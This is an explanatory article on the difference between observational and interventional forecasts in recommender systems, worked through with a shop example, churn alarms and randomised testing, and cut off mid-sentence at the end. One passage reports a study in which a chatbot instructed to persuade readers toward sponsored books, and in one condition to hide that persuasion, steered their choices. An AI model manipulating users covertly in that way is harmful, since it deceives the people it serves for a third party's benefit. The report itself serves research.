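# Observational and interventional prediction in recommender systems

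## What goes wrong when an accurate forecast is used to make recommendations

A recommender system is a program that chooses which few items from a large stock of products, films or articles to show a particular person. Online shops, streaming services and social networks use them. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, put their share of traffic at up to a third on several of the most popular websites. Most recommender systems work by prediction. Engineers fit a statistical model to records of what people clicked, bought or rated. The model assigns a probability to each pairing of person and item, and the program shows each person the items with the highest probabilities.

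An observational forecast is the probability of a purchase among people who received a given recommendation in past records. An interventional forecast is the probability of a purchase if someone sets the recommendation, regardless of what the recommender would otherwise have shown. In causal inference, the study of cause and effect, researchers write the first as P(Y | A=a) and the second as P(Y | do(A=a)), where A is the recommendation and Y is the behaviour. The two often differ because the recommender did not choose at random who received which recommendation. An observational forecast can therefore fit the records perfectly and still mislead a shop that uses it to decide what to recommend.

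Researchers on recommender systems have adopted this notation. In *Causal Collaborative Filtering*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual methods estimate how strongly a user and an item are associated in the data, whereas a recommender needs the probability that the user will like the item if the system recommends it. In *The Deconfounded Recommender*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018) ask what rating a user would give a film if forced to watch it.

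### A shop with two kinds of customer

Suppose that for each customer, a shop's assistant, which may be a ranking algorithm or a conversational program, either recommends a certain product (A=1) or makes no recommendation (A=0). Let Y=1 if the customer buys the product and Y=0 if not. Half of the customers are keen on this kind of product and half are indifferent. Keen customers buy with probability 0.60 after a recommendation and 0.50 without one, while indifferent customers buy with probability 0.20 and 0.10, respectively. The recommendation therefore raises every customer's probability of buying by 10 percentage points.

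The assistant did not spread its recommendations evenly. Its rule drew on browsing history, which differs between the two types, and it recommended the product to 80% of the keen customers and 20% of the indifferent ones. The rule that chose the recommendations in the recorded data is the logging policy. With every count at its expected value, a thousand customers leave these records:

| Customer type | With a recommendation | Of these, bought | Without one | Of these, bought |
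|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen (500) | 400 | 240 | 100 | 50 |
| Indifferent (500) | 100 | 20 | 400 | 40 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 260 | 500 | 90 |

An analyst who has the recommendations and the purchases, but not the customer types, works from the bottom row. The observational forecasts are then 260/500 = 0.52 and 90/500 = 0.18, which describe the records exactly. Testing them on held-out records would not expose any fault, because the same logging policy produced those records too. Ten times as much data would not expose one either, and would only make the two estimates more precise.

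If the shop recommends the product to all thousand customers, the 500 keen ones make 300 purchases and the 500 indifferent ones make 100, a rate of 0.40. If it recommends the product to nobody, the two groups make 250 and 50 purchases, a rate of 0.30. These rates are the interventional forecasts. The observational forecasts were 0.52 and 0.18, so the first was 12 percentage points too high and the second 12 points too low. A manager who relied on the observational forecasts would therefore expect recommending to everyone instead of no one to add 340 sales per thousand customers, when it would add 100.

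The recorded gap of 34 percentage points exceeds the true effect of 10 points because keen customers were more likely to receive the recommendation. They make up 80% of those who received it and 20% of those who did not, a difference of 60 points. With or without a recommendation, a keen customer is 40 points more likely to buy than an indifferent one. The difference in customer mix therefore adds 24 points (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24) to the true effect.

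### Conditioning and intervening

To condition on A=1 is to select records: the analyst keeps the customers who received the recommendation, discards the rest and counts purchases among those who remain. Selection changes the mix of people. To intervene, written do(A=1), is to keep all the customers and set the recommendation. With X for the customer's type, the two calculations look like this:

P(Y=1 | A=1) = Σₓ P(Y=1 | A=1, X=x) · P(X=x | A=1) = 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.52

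P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = Σₓ P(Y=1 | A=1, X=x) · P(X=x) = 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.40

The two lines have the same purchase probabilities and differ only in the weights. Conditioning weights each type by its share of the customers who received the recommendation, while intervening weights it by its share of all customers.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formally defined the do-operator using a structural model, which consists of a set of variables, a function that determines each variable from its direct causes and background factors, and a probability distribution over those background factors. The shop's model has three functions. One determines the customer's type, another determines the recommendation from inputs that include the type, and the third determines the purchase from the type and the recommendation. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines do(A=1) as replacing the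 function for the recommendation with the constant 1 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) is the probability of a purchase in the altered model.

The assumption that everything else stays the same could be false. If customers noticed that the assistant now recommends the same product to everyone and stopped paying attention, a keen customer's 0.60 would no longer hold, and 0.40 would also be wrong.

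A causal graph is a drawing of such a model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the shop it has three arrows before the intervention and two after it:

- In the records: X → A, X → Y, A → Y
- Under do(A=a): X → Y, A → Y

The intervention removes every arrow that points into A, and here there is only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that this is because an intervention overrides a variable's causes, whereas observing the variable's value provides information about them. In the shop, learning that a customer received the recommendation under the logging policy raises the probability that the customer is keen from 0.5 to 0.8. Once the owner has switched the assistant to recommend to everybody, learning that a customer received the recommendation leaves that probability at 0.5.

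The assistant set every recommendation in the shop's records, but it used information about the customer to do so, so the arrow from X to A is still there. Such records match do(A=a) without further adjustment only if the recommendation did not depend on anything else that affects purchases, as when a coin toss decides it. Some authors would still call these records interventional. *CSRec* (2024), a paper on recommendations from sequences of purchases, reserves "observational" for histories in which users picked what to buy and counts data on users' reactions to a recommender as interventional. That distinction is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but applying it to the shop's records does not remove the arrow from X to A.

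Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, places questions about association and questions about intervention on different levels of a hierarchy. Sales data can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which is an association. The question of what happens if the shop doubles a price concerns an intervention, and no amount of passively collected data can answer it without further assumptions about causes. In Pearl's view, a more complex model does not change this, because a deep neural network that optimises some property of the recorded data is still working with associations.

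### Confounding

A confounder influences both which recommendation a customer gets and what the customer does. In the shop, the confounder is customer type, which accounts for the entire 12-point error in each forecast. *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, a survey by Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), illustrates this with the old retail story of beer and diapers, which sell together because young fathers buy both. A system that has found the correlation will recommend beer to anyone with diapers in the basket, including the many who are not young fathers and don't want beer.

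The problem disappears if the shop has recorded each customer's type. In the records, keen customers buy with probability 0.60 when they get a recommendation and 0.50 when they don't, and indifferent customers buy with probability 0.20 and 0.10. These are also the interventional probabilities for each type. More generally, an observational forecast P(Y | X, A=a) agrees with P(Y | X, do(A=a)) when the features in X account for every common cause of recommendation and purchase and none of them is an effect of the recommendation.

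Observational and interventional predictions can also agree because of the logging policy. Xu, Fu and colleagues show in their 2021 paper that standard recommendation methods give the causal answer if users and items occur independently of each other in the data, an assumption they call possibly unrealistic. In the shop, this would mean that the assistant had recommended the product to the same share of keen and indifferent customers, ignoring the very information that personalised recommendation is meant to use.

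The shop cannot confirm from the same records that customer type is the only confounder. Pearl analyzes this three-variable graph and finds that its assumptions have no testable implications, because an arrow connects every pair of variables and no pattern in the data could contradict it. Suppose customers who had just received a bonus at work both browsed more (and so got more recommendations) and bought more. A table split into keen and indifferent customers would look orderly but still misstate the effect of recommendations. Wang and colleagues designed their method around this problem of unobserved confounders.

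Sharma and colleagues studied the size of this problem on Amazon, using browsing logs from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them. The logs covered about 23 million visits to product pages between September 2013 and May 2014. By a plain count, roughly 30% of page views came from clicks on recommendations. But a visitor who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended winter hat may well have wanted winter clothes in general, and might have searched for the hat anyway. Sharma and colleagues call this correlated demand, and it plays the same role as keenness in the invented shop.

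To avoid this problem, Sharma and colleagues looked for days when one product's traffic jumped to at least five times its usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed nearly flat. They found more than 4,000 products with such jumps. If interest in the recommended product holds steady, the recommendation caused the extra clicks from the busy page to that product. They estimated that about 3% of the extra visitors clicked through, and that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks on these products would probably have happened without the recommendations.

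The figure covers page views, not purchases, because the logs did not reliably identify purchases, and strictly it describes only the visitors who arrive in such surges. Still, the authors find it close to the estimate from a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site. Belluf and colleagues switched recommendations on or off at random for 600,000 users over a month in 2012, and recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9%. Naive counts in the literature range from 10 to 30% of site activity.

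### A change of policy

Suppose the analyst leaves recommendations out of the forecast and predicts purchases from customer type alone. The records contain 290 purchases among 500 keen customers and 60 among 500 indifferent ones, so the forecasts are 0.58 and 0.12. The forecast cannot be confounded, because it makes no comparison between customers with and without a recommendation. The average forecast for the shop is 0.35, which matches the recorded purchase rate.

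The forecast stops being accurate as soon as the shop changes what the assistant does. Recommending to everyone gives 0.40 and recommending to no one gives 0.30, but the forecast is 0.35 either way. This is because the forecast depends on the logging policy. The 0.58 for keen customers is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50, the average of their chances with and without the recommendation, weighted by how often the old assistant made it. If everyone gets the recommendation, the forecast is 2 points too low for keen customers, most of whom were already getting it, and 8 points too low for indifferent ones.

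This fault is easy to miss in practice because the forecast itself can be the reason for the change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of performative prediction, gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk.

In medicine, a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with good predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours.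 But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner. The model then separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before, and a hospital that monitored only this would record a success. The paper's theorem covers a deliberately simple setting, with one two-valued feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. In that setting, the conditions for harm do not depend on the model's accuracy on historical data.

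A mild version of this problem occurs in the shop. Suppose the assistant recommends the product only to customers whose forecast exceeds one half, which means all the keen customers and none of the indifferent ones. Keen customers now buy at a rate of 0.60 and indifferent ones at 0.10, so the forecasts of 0.58 and 0.12 are each within 2 points, and the gap between the two types has widened. The forecast passes its check, but total sales are still 350 per thousand customers, the same as under the old policy. Recommending to everyone would have brought in 50 more.

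### A recommendation that nobody has made before

The shop now considers a new message (A=2), such as the same product with a promise of free returns. No row of the records has A=2, so calculating the observational forecast P(Y=1 | A=2) from them means dividing zero by zero. A fitted model will still output a number for the new message, but that number comes from how the model extrapolates, not from any customer's reaction to it.

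Pearl's example of the doubled price illustrates this problem as well as confounding. Customers may react differently than they did to earlier price rises, unless the shop can reproduce the market conditions under which the price once reached that level. Experiments do not remove this restriction by themselves. *Causal effects in microbiomes using interventional calculus* points out, in a different field, that data from an intervention cover only the values the experimenter set. Similarly, a randomised trial of two messages does not test a third.

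A system may also have made a recommendation to some kinds of customers but never to others. If the logging policy had recommended the product to every keen customer and to no indifferent one, the records would show a purchase rate of 0.60 for keen customers with the recommendation and 0.10 for indifferent customers without it. The rate for indifferent customers with the recommendation could be anything from 0 to 1. So even if the shop knows each customer's type, the average purchase rate if it recommends the product to everyone could be anywhere between 0.30 and 0.80.

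The condition that fails is overlap, which requires that every recommendation being forecast had a positive probability, in the data, for every kind of customer concerned. This probability is called the propensity. One standard formula for computing interventional probabilities from records corrects for an uneven logging policy by weighting, which involves dividing by the propensity, so the formula is undefined where the propensity is zero. An analyst can then make a forecast only by assuming something about customers that the records do not contain, for instance that they respond to free returns much as they once responded to free delivery.

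### When an observational forecast is enough

Many forecasts don't have these problems because they don't affect recommendations. If the shop wants to know how many units to keep in the warehouse, and the answer doesn't influence what the assistant recommends, then the right figure is 350 sales per thousand customers rather than either interventional forecast. This holds only as long as nobody changes the assistant for some other reason. If colleagues retrain the ranking algorithm every month, a stock planner's forecast can become wrong even though the planner changed nothing.

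The planner is therefore relying on the policy staying unchanged. As long as the assistant keeps recommending to 80% of keen customers and 20% of indifferent ones, and the mix of customers stays the same, 52% of those who get the recommendation will buy. Outside changes, such as the ageing of a population in Fybish and Susnjak's medical examples, can still make the forecast less accurate, but they can do the same to interventional forecasts.

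Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in their setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it changed nothing, so it was useless for decisions. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, the outcome occurs in 58% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.58. In the shop, a keen customer's purchase rate is 0.50 plus 0.10 times the share of keen customers who get the recommendation, so a forecast of 0.58 stays calibrated only if that share is still 80%. The result applies to forecasts made from a person's features alone. Forecasts that also take the recommendation as an input, like the shop's 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, can stay accurate under any policy and still be useful for decisions.

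In the remaining case, recommendations have no effect, but a forecast can still be wrong under intervention. Suppose that keen customers in the example now buy with probability 0.50 and indifferent ones with probability 0.10, whatever the assistant does. A forecast based on type alone is then right under every policy, but one based on the recommendation alone is not. In the records, the purchase rate is 0.42 for customers with a recommendation and 0.18 for those without, while the true probability under either intervention is 0.30.

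The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case with the same structure, in which a woman's occasional potassium deficiency causes her both to eat bananas and to get migraines. Her probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on days when she does not. If an intervention determined whether she ate one, the probability would be 0.26 either way, so giving up bananas would deprive her of something she enjoys without preventing any migraines. A shop that attributed its gap of 0.24 to the assistant would be making the same mistake and paying for recommendations that produce no additional sales.

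## Stating exactly what is to be forecast

A purchase rate of 0.40 belongs to a particular set of customers who all receive a particular recommendation, and it would change with either. Statisticians use the word estimand for an exact definition of the quantity an analysis is after. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, list five things such a definition has to fix when a prediction will guide a choice of treatment. They write about medicine, but their list works for the shop too:

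| Choice to fix | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Customers | Everyone who visits, half of them keen and half indifferent |
| Moment of use | Just before the assistant decides what to show |
| Recommendations | The product (A=1) or nothing (A=0) |
| Outcome and period | The customer buys the product within, say, seven days |
| Features | The customer's type |

Features must be available when the assistant makes the forecast. A click on the recommendation predicts a purchase very well, but it can't be a feature because the assistant decides what to show before anyone clicks.

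The options compared should always include making no recommendation, because the probability of the behaviour after a recommendation doesn't show how much the recommendation contributed. For keen customers, the probability is 0.60 with a recommendation and 0.50 without one. The uplift, which is the difference the recommendation makes to the probability, is therefore 0.10.

"None" also needs a definition if the outcome comes some time after the decision. Luijken and colleagues consider a woman with a high-risk pregnancy and her risk of serious harm to herself or the child 72 hours after labour starts. If the doctors don't perform a caesarean at the start, they might rule it out altogether, keep it available as in usual care, or perform one as soon as the child's heart rate becomes abnormal. Each plan has its own risk. In the shop, A=0 could mean showing nothing on this visit and returning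 to the old policy tomorrow, or showing nothing for all seven days. The shop's figures make sense only under the second reading. *CSRec* makes the sequence explicit by putting all recommendations up to the present inside the do-operator.

### One recommendation, a policy, or the whole system

The smallest intervention sets whether one customer with known features x gets the recommendation, and its forecast is P(Y=1 | X=x, do(A=a)). The shop has four such forecasts, because each of the two types of customer can get the recommendation or not.

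Shops mostly choose rules for making recommendations, not single recommendations. Such a rule, called a recommending policy π, assigns a probability π(a | x) to making recommendation a to a customer with features x. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses do(π) to mean replacing the rule that previously determined the action with π. The extreme policies are recommending to everyone, with probability 1, and recommending to no one, with probability 0, as *Incremental causal effects* (2021) points out for treatments in general.

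The forecast for a policy is an average of the forecasts for single recommendations:

P(Y=1 | do(π)) = Σₓ P(X=x) Σₐ π(a | x) · P(Y=1 | X=x, do(A=a))

The inner sum averages over the recommendations that a customer of type x might get, and the outer sum averages over the types. Under "recommend to keen customers only", keen customers get the recommendation with probability 1 and indifferent ones with probability 0, so

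P(Y=1 | do(π)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35

This matches the old assistant's sales rate because both policies recommend the product to half of all customers, and each recommendation raises the chance of a sale by 10 percentage points no matter who gets it. Any policy that recommends the product to half of the customers will have a sales rate of 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35.

If the uplift varied, the shop could not work out the result of recommending to only some customers from its forecasts for recommending to everyone and to no one. Suppose the recommendation raised keen customers' probability from 0.50 to 0.70 and left indifferent customers at 0.10. The forecasts for everyone and no one would still be 0.40 and 0.30, but recommending only to keen customers would now give 0.40, as much as recommending to everyone. For the same reason, X has to include every variable the new policy uses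 to choose customers. If a policy selects customers who have just received a bonus, evaluating it requires forecasts for those customers rather than for the average keen customer.

Companies usually compare recommenders with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one version or the other. The treatment is the recommendation policy itself, as *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) notes. If the shop tested its old policy against "keen customers only", it would find no difference on average, since both give 0.35. A manager who concluded that recommendations don't work would mistake a result about two policies for a result about A.

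The broadest intervention switches the whole system on or off. In the shop, "off" means no recommendations. In another business, it might mean that staff go back to choosing products by hand, or that the website shows its bestsellers. The forecast for "off" is then a forecast of outcomes under that older practice, not under do(A=0). Similarly, if the system only shows a prediction to employees, who then decide what to do, the effect of switching it on depends on how they use the prediction.

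### A churn alarm

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) studies systems of this kind. In the paper's notation, D=1 means the system is on, D=0 means it is off, and θ stands for the parameters of its prediction model. One of the paper's examples is churn (customers cancelling), where a possible response is to offer a discount.

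Suppose the shop also sells a monthly subscription and has a thousand subscribers. When left alone, 200 restless subscribers each cancel within the month with probability 0.70, and 800 settled ones with probability 0.05. A discount lowers the risk to 0.30 for restless subscribers and makes no difference to settled ones. With the system off, nobody gets a discount and 180 people leave. With it on, the system flags the restless subscribers, a retention desk gives them all the discount, and 100 people leave. Now let Y=1 mean that a subscriber leaves, so that E[Y], the expected value of Y, is the share who leave. The four definitions then work out as follows:

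- The deployment effect is the change in the average outcome from switching the system on: E[Y | do(D=1, Θ=θ)] − E[Y | do(D=0)] = 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08.
- The retraining effect is the change from replacing the current model θ with a new one θ′: E[Y | do(D=1, Θ=θ′)] − E[Y | do(D=1, Θ=θ)]. If the new model flags nobody, this is 0.18 − 0.10 = +0.08.
- The baseline predictor is the forecast for each kind of subscriber with the system off: E[Y | X, do(D=0)], which is 0.70 for restless subscribers and 0.05 for settled ones.
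- The performative bias is the distortion that the system's own use introduces into that relation: E[Y | X, do(D=1, Θ=θ)] − E[Y | X, do(D=0)]. For restless subscribers it is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and for settled ones it is zero.

The retention desk needs the baseline predictor. Once the alarm is in use, a forecast of 0.30 for restless subscribers would match the records, but only because the desk keeps giving them discounts. If the desk took 0.30 to be the risk without a discount and stopped offering discounts, 70% of these subscribers would leave. Boeken and colleagues show, in an example with three rounds of data, how ordinary retraining can lead to this mistake. An alarm of 0.70 is meant to prompt the desk to offer a discount, so that fewer than 70% cancel. If someone scored the alarm against cancellations after the discount, any loss function (a rule that assigns a penalty to each miss)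 would penalize the forecast because the discount worked.

Their Proposition 6 gives a formal argument for the baseline predictor. It assumes that there is only one possible action and that the desk takes it exactly when the forecast exceeds ε(x), the risk that would remain for a subscriber with features x after the action. It also assumes that nobody acts when the system is off, that the system changes the outcome only through the action, and that, given x and the action, the probability of leaving is the same whether the system is on or off. Under these assumptions, using the baseline predictor minimizes the risk for every kind of subscriber and, among the predictors that do so, leads to the action least often. In the example, restless subscribers get the discount because 0.70 exceeds 0.30, while settled subscribers don't because their forecast and remaining risk are both 0.05.

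The proposition doesn't show that the baseline predictor is the only good one, because under the same rule a forecast of 0.90 for restless subscribers would lead to exactly the same discounts. The rule also leaves out the cost of the discount, so the desk would give it to someone whose risk fell from 0.70 to 0.69. Finally, the baseline predictor supplies only one of the two numbers the desk needs for the decision. The other is ε(x), an interventional forecast, P(Y=1 | X=x, do(A=1)), which the proposition takes as given.

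Boeken and colleagues describe the action as certain to lower the risk to a known level, but retention offers don't always do that. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) distinguishes "lost causes", who leave despite any action, from "sleeping dogs", who leave because of it, perhaps because a call reminds them of a subscription they were thinking of cancelling. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports a company that had sent retention messages to every customer with a retention score below 0.391. Customers with very low scores reacted negatively to the messages. A policy based on estimated uplift targeted only 6.47% of customers and retained more customers overall. The formal rule in Proposition 6 would not target sleeping dogs, because their ε(x) is above their baseline risk, but a retention desk that used one cut-off for everybody would contact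 them and make them more likely to leave.

### "This customer will probably leave"

Retention staff could read this sentence as "unless we act" or "whatever we do". A restless subscriber fits the first reading, with a risk of 0.70 under do(A=0) and 0.30 under do(A=1). A subscriber who is about to move abroad fits the second, with a risk of 0.70 under both. The sentence is true of both subscribers, but a discount would be wasted on the one who is moving. Giving a separate forecast for each intervention removes the ambiguity.

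The sentence could also describe what happens under the desk's current practice, and this too has more than one version. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, separate four meanings of "a patient's risk" when some patients start a treatment after the prediction. To see how far apart these can be, suppose the desk offers the discount to a randomly chosen half of the restless subscribers at the start of the month, before anyone has left. The forecast for a restless subscriber is then one of these:

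| Meaning | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Leaving, with or without a discount, under the desk's current practice | 0.50 |
| Composite | Leaving or receiving the discount | 0.85 |
| While untreated | Leaving without having received the discount | 0.35 |
| Hypothetical | Leaving if the desk offered no discounts | 0.70 |

All four are correct, but only the hypothetical risk of 0.70 can inform the decision to offer a discount, because the other three become inaccurate as soon as the desk changes how often it offers one. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, a calculator of the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers started with people who were not taking statins but ignored whether they began taking them later. If statins work, a doctor who reads the result as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may treat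 too few patients. Estimating the hypothetical risk from records, however, requires strong assumptions about who got treated.

### Recommendations that vary in wording

Using the expression do(A=1) assumes that "recommend the product" describes a single action. *Causality-Aware Neighborhood Methods for Recommender Systems* (2020) mentions that a shop could recommend a product by browser pop-up or by e-mail, and assumes that each dataset contains only one method. This assumption is hard to maintain for a conversational assistant.

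Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. When a chatbot put the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. When the chatbot had the same interface but was told to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. When it was also told to hide its persuasion, 40.7% did. All three conditions would have the same value of A in a log that recorded only "recommended".

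In causal inference, the assumption that all versions of a treatment produce the same outcome has the name treatment variation irrelevance. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how badly it can fail for text, although in their study the readers were language models and not customers. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, but merely paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. They take three remedies from the older literature, and each has an equivalent in the shop:

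- fix the exact text of the recommendation;
- vary the text and check that the purchase rate stays about the same;
- forecast an average over a stated mix of texts.

For a conversational assistant, the average is often the only practical choice. A=1 then means "let this program, with these instructions, recommend the product in its own words", and the forecast applies only while the program and its instructions stay the same. Comparing two tones of voice is difficult. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that instructing a language model to change one concept in a text may also change others that tend to occur with it, so a friendlier message may also be longer or promise more.

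### Lists of products

Most recommenders show several products at once, and a customer's response to one depends on the others. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) gives the example of a homepage, where interest in the items near the top reduces interest in those lower down because attention is limited. Forecasts for each product shown alone therefore can't simply be added up. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, raises the same difficulty about actions in general, since the probabilities under action A and those under action B don't by themselves determine what happens when someone does both.

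Treating the entire list as the recommendation gives a clean definition, but a shop that shows five products in order from a stock of a hundred has about nine billion possible lists, and its records will contain almost none of them. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016) concludes that any method for large lists has to assume some structure, either in how people respond or in how the value of the page depends on its parts. The statement of the forecast should include that assumption.

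### Customers who affect one another

The policy formula also assumes that a customer's behaviour depends only on that customer's own recommendation, which researchers call "no interference". Suppose the shop has 350 units in stock for its thousand customers. If it recommends the product to everyone, 400 will want to buy and 50 will find it sold out, so the purchase rate is 0.35 instead of 0.40. The forecast of 0.60 for a keen customer could still be right if the assistant recommended the product to her and few others. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) states more generally that, under interference, effects depend on how the treatment is distributed across units. A complete forecast would have to specify what every other customer is recommended.

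The resulting errors can be large. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites an auction experiment by Blake and Coey in which interference among bidders made the estimated effect wrong by a factor of two. Customers can also affect one another without competing for stock, because a recommender learns from everyone's behaviour. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes how, when the two groups in an A/B test share data, what one group does changes what the other sees.

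A 2024 framework for auditing recommenders helps to keep these influences apart. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, require an auditor to name the intervention, the outcome and the number that summarises the outcome. For a customer i, with recommendation Aᵢ and reaction Oᵢ, and with D₋ᵢ for the recorded history of all the other customers (not the on/off switch D), they distinguish:

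- P(Oᵢ | do(A)), how the customer would react to a different recommendation;
- P(Oᵢ | do(D₋ᵢ)), how the customer would react if other people had behaved differently;
- P(Aᵢ | do(Oᵢ)), what the assistant would recommend if the customer had reacted differently.

In the causal graph, other people's data can affect a customer's reaction by two routes. The data help determine the recommendation, and they may also influence the reaction directly, as when a product page displays a high average rating. Suppose the shop removes a batch of fake five-star reviews and sales fall. The assistant may have stopped recommending the product, or customers may have seen the lower rating and lost interest. Setting the recommendation Aᵢ by intervention blocks only the first route, so a forecast under do(Aᵢ=1) may still change if other customers' data change.

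### Tastes that change over months

The assumption that half of the customers are keen whatever the assistant does is reasonable over seven days, but may not be over a year. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that any recommending policy will influence users' preferences to some extent, so whoever chooses a policy is also partly choosing what people will come to like. It compares these shifts with how preferences would have developed without a recommender.

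In the policy formula, P(X=x) then becomes P(X=x | do(π)), with X measured at the later date, because customer type is now partly an effect of the policy. If a year of recommendations to everyone turned 100 of the 500 indifferent customers into keen ones, the purchase rate at the end of the year would be 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.44, not 0.40.

The recommender can change as well. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised these clips in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing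 some users too little celebrity content, learned this from their reactions to the clips, and went on recommending similar videos.

If the outcome is use a month later, "promote these clips for a week" is an incomplete description of the intervention, because the forecaster also has to specify whether the recommender keeps learning in the meantime. The length of the period matters even without retraining. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports a nine-week test of podcast recommendations chosen for their long-term value. In week eight, users who received them listened to podcasts for 1.7% more minutes. According to the paper, simple measurements taken early can severely underestimate the long-run effect.

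## Testing whether recommendations change behaviour

Once the shop has chosen the customers, the recommendation, the outcome and the period, it can test the interventional forecasts by carrying out the interventions. Instead of following its usual rule, the assistant tosses a coin for each customer, recommending the product after heads and nothing after tails. Seven days later, the shop compares the groups' purchase rates. Because only the coin decides who gets the recommendation, both groups have about the same mix of keen and indifferent customers, and the expected purchase rates are 0.40 with the recommendation and 0.30 without it. The shop doesn't need a list of confounders for this test, or even to know that there are two types of customer.

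How many customers the test needs depends on two error rates. The significance level is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none, and the power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when there is one. Common choices are 5% and 80%. If the purchase rates are p₁ with the recommendation and p₀ without it, the usual approximation for the number of customers in each group is

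n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. To detect 0.40 against 0.30, the shop needs about 350 customers per group. To detect 0.31 against 0.30, it needs about 33,000, because an effect one tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many customers.

The number of customers needed also depends on what the shop randomises. Suppose the shop randomly assigns each customer to either the old assistant, which recommends the product to half of all customers, or no assistant. The expected rates are then 0.35 and 0.30, and the test needs about 1,370 customers per group. Half of the customers in the first group never get the recommendation, which halves the difference and makes the test about four times as large.

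Each customer should stay in the group assigned by the coin flip for the full seven days, since a customer who gets the recommendation on Monday may come back and buy on Thursday. The shop should also count every customer in their assigned group, including those who never looked at the recommendation. Dropping them would bring back the selection that the coin flip removed.

### Comparing the result with the observational forecast

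The difference in purchase rate between the two groups is the effect of the recommendation. To check its observational forecasts, the shop has to compare each one with the purchase rate in the matching group. It forecast a rate of 0.52 for customers with a recommendation, but the rate in the test was about 0.40. With 350 customers in the group, the standard error of that rate is 2.6 percentage points, so a gap of 12 points is far too large to be due to chance.

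A test that finds no effect doesn't show that the forecast is right, since the observational forecasts were also wrong in the earlier variant of the example, where recommendations changed nothing. Forecasts can also be right when recommendations do have an effect, as the forecasts by customer type are. To confirm the 10-point effect within each type, the shop would need about 385 keen customers and 196 indifferent ones in each group.

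### A detection test

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn the randomised comparison into a procedure for detecting outcome performativity, their term for a prediction that influences the very outcome it predicts. They call it OPAB, for Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, and intend it for use before anyone has trained or deployed a model. It handles outcomes and predictions with two values each:

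1. Choose a set of people and a significance level, such as 0.05.
2. For each person, toss a fair coin to decide whether to issue the prediction 0 or 1, ignoring everything known about that person.
3. Wait for the outcome and enter it in a table with one column for each prediction.
4. Compare the two columns with a chi-squared test, or with Fisher's exact test if a cell is empty.
5. If the p-value is at or below the chosen level, conclude that the predictions affect the outcomes.

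In the shop, a prediction reaches the customer only as a recommendation, so the coin would decide the recommendation.

The second step is essential. A classifier sorts people into groups with different outcomes, so outcomes will differ from one prediction to another even if nobody hears the predictions. The shop's customers with a forecast of 0.58 buy more often than those with a forecast of 0.12, and would do so without any assistant.

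Gower-Winter and Krempl also calculate how many people the test needs. They write down the average table that would result from N people per group with outcome rates α₀ and α₁, compute its chi-squared statistic, and solve for the N at which the statistic reaches 3.84, the critical value at the 5% level:

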